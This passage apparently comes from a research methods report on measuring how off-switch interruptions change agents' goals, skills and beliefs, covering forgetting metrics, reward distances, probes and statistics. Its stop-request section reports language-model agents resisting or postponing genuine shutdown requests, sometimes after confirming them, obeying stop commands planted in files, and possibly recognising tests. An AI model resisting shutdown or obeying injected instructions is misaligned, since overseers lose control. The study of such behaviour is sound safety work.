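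Experimenters can compare policies by putting copies of a switched agent and its twin in the same situations, turning interruptions off and measuring the reward each collects. The situations should come from both agents' histories, because an agent may do better in situations it has encountered before.

A table of tasks shows what each agent has forgotten. Let *a*_{k,i} be the agent's score on task *i* after it has trained on task *k*. De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2022), in *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning*, give the standard formula for average forgetting after *k* tasks:

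$$F_k=\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{i=1}^{k-1}\bigl(a_{i,i}-a_{k,i}\bigr)$$

| After training on | Score on task 1 | Score on task 2 | Score on task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 90 | – | – |
| Task 2 | 60 | 80 | – |
| Task 3 | 70 | 50 | 85 |

In this example, the agent has lost 20 points on task 1 and 30 on task 2, so average forgetting is 25. The formula leaves out the earlier fall to 60 on task 1. If tasks recur, experimenters can measure each loss from the end of the latest visit instead.

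Gains and losses can also offset each other in an average, so *PATH-Bench* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counts them separately. Language-model agents with memories did a test task, then a few helpful tasks, then 100 more tasks with the test task repeated at intervals. In one condition, most of the 100 tasks were of a kind that tended to interfere with the test task. One agent on coding problems still scored 5 points above its starting level on average, so an overseer who compared only the start and the end would have missed that it averaged 18 points below the level it had reached after the helpful tasks.

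### Telling a changed goal from a lost skill

For goals, experimenters can reuse Brown and Young's choices between pairs of objects. Suppose each agent gets 100 episodes with a cross and a ring:

| Agent | Reaches the cross first | Reaches the ring first | Reaches neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uninterrupted twin | 60 | 30 | 10 |
| Switched agent A | 30 | 15 | 55 |
| Switched agent B | 30 | 60 | 10 |

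Both switched agents reach the cross half as often as the twin. Agent A still chooses the cross twice as often as the ring, so it has probably become worse at finding its way. Agent B finds its way as well as the twin but now prefers the ring. Brown and Young recorded the episodes in which an agent reached neither object within 200 steps, so their data can distinguish worse navigation from a changed preference.

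A loss of skill can also affect one object more than the other. An agent that ignores a ring even when nothing else is in the maze may not want the ring, or may no longer know how to reach it. Experimenters could briefly train a copy of the agent to reach rings. If the copy improves almost at once, the agent probably still had the skill.

Preference scores can then summarise the choices, and Plaut's persistence measure could express how much of an earlier goal survives.

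### Distances between reward functions

Some agents keep an explicit estimate of the reward function. The robot that Jeon and colleagues describe, for example, revises its estimate whenever someone presses the off switch. Experimenters can compare two such estimates directly, but subtracting one set of rewards from the other would be misleading, because quite different rewards can lead to the same behaviour.

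Doubling every reward doesn't change which policy is best. Nor does shaping, which assigns a number Φ(*s*) to each state and adds γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*) to the reward for moving from *s* to *s′*. Suppose Φ is 0 in the aisle and 10 at the door, with a discount factor of 0.9. A robot that steps to the door gains an extra 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9. If it steps back, it loses 10, which is worth 9 after one step of discounting, so the detour gains it nothing. Over an endless run, everything cancels except the starting value:

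$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\bigl[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\bigr]=-\Phi(s_0)$$

Potential-based shaping changes the return of every policy that starts in the same state by the same amount, so the policies' ranking stays the same. If a measure treated the shaped reward as different from the original, experimenters would find a changed goal in an agent that had no reason to act differently.

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, solve this with a distance called EPIC. It first converts each reward function to a standard form:

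$$C(R)(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\mathbb{E}\bigl[\gamma R(s',A,S')-R(s,A,S')-\gamma R(S,A,S')\bigr]$$

Here *S*, *A* and *S′* are states and actions drawn at random. Shaping changes the first term and the average by opposite amounts, so it does not change *C*(*R*). If ρ is the correlation between two standard forms over a chosen set of transitions, the distance is √((1 − ρ)/2). It is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposite ones.

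A distance between reward functions can detect differences that don't show up in ordinary behaviour. In Gleave and colleagues' example, a person ranks three states A, B, C from best to worst, but an agent has learned the ranking A, C, B. The agent behaves perfectly until A becomes unavailable, and then it goes to C, the worst state.

EPIC's random draws can include impossible moves, such as a robot jumping between buildings. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that a learned reward function may give inaccurate values for moves unlike its training data. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) proposes a family of distances that take account of how the environment responds. A STARC distance is zero exactly when two reward functions rank all policies in the same order. It also sets upper and lower limits on an agent's worst-case loss from pursuing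 one reward function instead of the other. In small random worlds, a STARC distance correlated at 0.856 with the actual loss, compared with 0.778 for EPIC.

Estimates of the distance between reward functions can be poor in larger environments. In a simulated task with continuous movement, Skalse and colleagues estimated a distance of about 0.90 between a reward function and a shaped version of it, although the true distance was 0. The estimate for the exact opposite reward was 1.71. They think the method turned all the noise into positive distance. Experimenters should therefore also measure the distance between agents with identical training, and attribute only the distance above that baseline to switching.

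Most agents have no explicit reward function, so experimenters would have to infer one from an agent's choices in several environments. To do so, they would have to assume what the agent believes and how heavily it discounts the future. If frequent switches shortened the agent's planning horizon, experimenters who assumed the old horizon could wrongly infer that its goal had changed.

### Measuring beliefs

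Goals and beliefs are hard to separate because both shape the same behaviour. A robot that stays out of the yard may want to be indoors or may expect someone to stop it outside. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) describes three related problems. The first is to work out a policy from an environment and a goal, and the second is to infer a goal from an environment and a policy. The paper solves the third, which is to recover a model of the environment from an agent's policy when its goals are known.

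The method gives the agent goals that it can achieve in either of two incompatible ways. Suppose a robot may drop ten boxes and succeed if people put at least *k* of them back on the shelf, or it may commit to the opposite outcome and succeed if they put back fewer than *k*. A robot that expects people to replace 80% of dropped boxes should pick the first option when *k* is 8 and the second when *k* is 9. A robot that expects 20% should switch between 2 and 3. The value of *k* at which the robot switches therefore indicates what share of the boxes it expects people to replace.

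Let *P* be the true probability of some result, *n* the number of steps in the longest goals the agent can handle, and δ its maximum failure rate relative to the best possible agent. Richens and colleagues proved that the error in the recovered probability is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The error is at most 0.1 when a result has even odds and the agent handles 51-step goals as well as possible. The method also worked well on average in a random world with 20 states, even though the agent failed completely at some goals. The method can't recover anything from an agent that pursues only immediate outcomes.

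The theorem concerns how the world really works, but distortion may leave an agent with false beliefs. Richens and colleagues note that the same algorithm recovers the agent's own model if the agent acts almost optimally according to that model. The proof covers fully observable environments, and *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends it to some partially observable ones.

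Experimenters can sometimes measure the expected chance of interruption directly, by reading it from a model-based agent's model or asking a language model for an estimate. Offering the agent a choice between jobs can then test whether it acts on that estimate. Suppose the estimate is 1% per step, and an interruption cancels the reward. A 40-step job with a reward of 2 is then worth about 1.34, so an agent that prefers a quick job with a reward of 1 is either acting on a higher estimate or discounting the future heavily.

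A probe, meaning a simple classifier trained on a network's internal activity, could also test whether an agent expects to be interrupted. High accuracy alone wouldn't show that it does. If operators always stop a robot near the ramp, a probe could succeed just by detecting the ramp, and it might do equally well on a twin that nobody ever stopped. Experimenters should therefore measure how much better a probe does on the switched agent than on its twin. They should train a new probe for each version of each agent, because Richens and colleagues warn that probes may need retraining after weight updates. An old probe could fail because the network now stores the same information differently.

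### Stop requests in recorded runs

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, October 2026) introduced a test of how language-model agents respond to interruption. The software takes a record of an agent at work, cuts the record off at some point, adds a request to stop and asks a model to continue. The model can stop, postpone the shutdown, refuse it, or first check a digital signature that shows whether the request came from the authorised operator.

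The six requests were a plain order to stop, an emergency halt from a human overseer, a production failure that needs the computing resources, a scheduled shutdown, a cancelled task and a warning that the token budget is nearly used up. Biyani and colleagues tested seven models with each request at ten points in each of 150 records, 63,000 tests in total. The records came from bug-fixing tasks in SWE-bench Verified, command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 2 and real developers' sessions in SWE-chat. Models failed to comply most often in the command-line tasks, in 3.6% of tests, compared with 1.4% for the developers' sessions and 0.8% for the bug-fixing tasks.

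The researchers also ran a smaller test without signatures. In a third test, they hid unauthorised stop requests in files and query results, and the correct response was to keep working. The table gives the results for Terminal-Bench tasks.

| Model | Failed to comply, signature check available | Failed to comply, no signature | Stopped for a hidden request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
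| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Without signatures, some of what looks like resistance may be reasonable suspicion. Fable 5 often ignored genuine requests but almost never followed hidden ones, while Gemini 3.1 Pro did the reverse. But suspicion can't explain every failure, because in the SWE-chat tests, 60.8% of the non-compliant responses came after the model had confirmed the request was genuine.

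These results don't show why a model responded as it did. A model may carry on because its training rewarded finished tasks, because it learned to distrust instructions that appear in the middle of a job, or because of how people had interrupted it before. The seven models differ in all these ways and many others. The models' stated reasons don't establish the cause either, and in the SWE-bench tests 52% of the non-compliant responses included no reason. Biyani and colleagues also note that they tested only goals given in the prompt, not goals acquired in training, and that an agent that persuaded its operator never to ask for a shutdown would pass their tests.

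Experimenters could give the same records and requests to two agents whose training differed only in how often someone interrupted them, then compare the results. The records should come from a third agent, so that neither of the two has the advantage of continuing its own work.

### Testing frozen copies

*When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) argues that test results for an agent that keeps learning go out of date. But repeated tests become part of the agent's training, and it may learn to pass them.

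Experimenters can avoid this by testing a copy of the agent, including its weights, stored experience and notes. They turn off updates in the copy and delete it after the test, while the original continues training without seeing the test. Each test needs a fresh copy so that the agent's memory of one doesn't affect the next. Yang and colleagues applied a similar rule in *PATH-Bench*, where the repeated test task never updated an agent's memory.

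The copies should come from many points in training. De Lange and colleagues trained an image classifier on 20 tasks, one after another, while it rehearsed stored examples from earlier tasks. When they tested it after every update, its lowest accuracy on earlier tasks averaged 0.5%. Testing every 1,000 updates missed some brief collapses and gave a figure of 3.6%. At the end of training, average accuracy across all tasks was 33%. An agent might similarly behave badly for a short time after each switch but look normal at the end of every phase. Tests of fast and slow switchers should therefore take place at matching points in a phase, including immediately after a switch.

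This limits how much each test can cover. Running 100 episodes for each of Brown and Young's 276 object pairs takes 27,600 episodes per copy. With 50 agents at each of four switching rates and ten copies of each agent, the total would be 55 million. Using only five well-chosen pairs would reduce the total to 1 million.

A frozen copy can still recognise a test from cues it learned in ordinary work. Twins may also differ in this ability, since an agent that has been through 2,000 switches has had much more practice at telling environments apart. Twins with the same goals could then behave differently in a test because one is better at recognising it. Records of real work may help. When Biyani and colleagues asked two other language models how likely each transcript was to be a test, the average estimate was 0.79 for the developers' sessions and at least 0.95 for the benchmarks. These estimates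 don't show what the tested models recognised. Experimenters could also add and remove likely giveaways and check whether the agent's choices change.

### How many agents?

If an agent chooses the cross about half the time, its choice rate measured over 100 episodes has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5/100) = 0.05. The standard error of the difference between two such agents is √2 times as large, or about 0.07. More episodes would make the estimates for those two agents more precise, but agents trained with identical settings can still differ because of their random seeds, the numbers that determine chance events such as the order of the mazes.

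This variation has misled researchers before. In *How Many Random Seeds?*, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) compared two groups of five training runs, all using the same algorithm, and found a significant difference (p = 0.031). *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) reports a similar comparison with p = 0.0016. How much the experiment can show about switching therefore depends on the number of training runs, not the number of episodes.

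*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends starting with a pilot of about ten seeds. If *s* is the standard deviation of the difference between paired agents and Δ is the smallest difference worth detecting, the usual approximation for the number of pairs is

$$n\approx 7.84\left(\frac{s}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

This gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of Δ at the 5% significance level. Suppose that agents with identical training vary in their true choice rates with a standard deviation of 0.15. Adding the error from 100 episodes gives *s* = √(2 × 0.15² + 0.07²), or about 0.22. Detecting a difference of 0.1 then takes about 40 pairs of agents, and would still take about 36 with unlimited episodes.

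With only five pairs, the standard error of the average difference would be 0.1, as large as the effect. An experimenter who pooled the episodes as if one agent had produced them all would calculate a standard error of 0.03 and treat the same difference as strong evidence.

Testing many choices at once creates false positives too. If switching had no effect and experimenters tested all 276 object pairs at the 5% level, they would expect about 14 significant differences by chance. They should therefore name in advance the main comparison, such as the black cross against the black ring.

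A non-significant result isn't by itself evidence against distortion, because there may have been too few agents to detect it. To rule out a meaningful distortion, experimenters would need a 95% confidence interval entirely within the range they consider negligible, such as −0.1 to 0.1. If switching had no effect, about 53 pairs would give them an 80% chance of getting such an interval.
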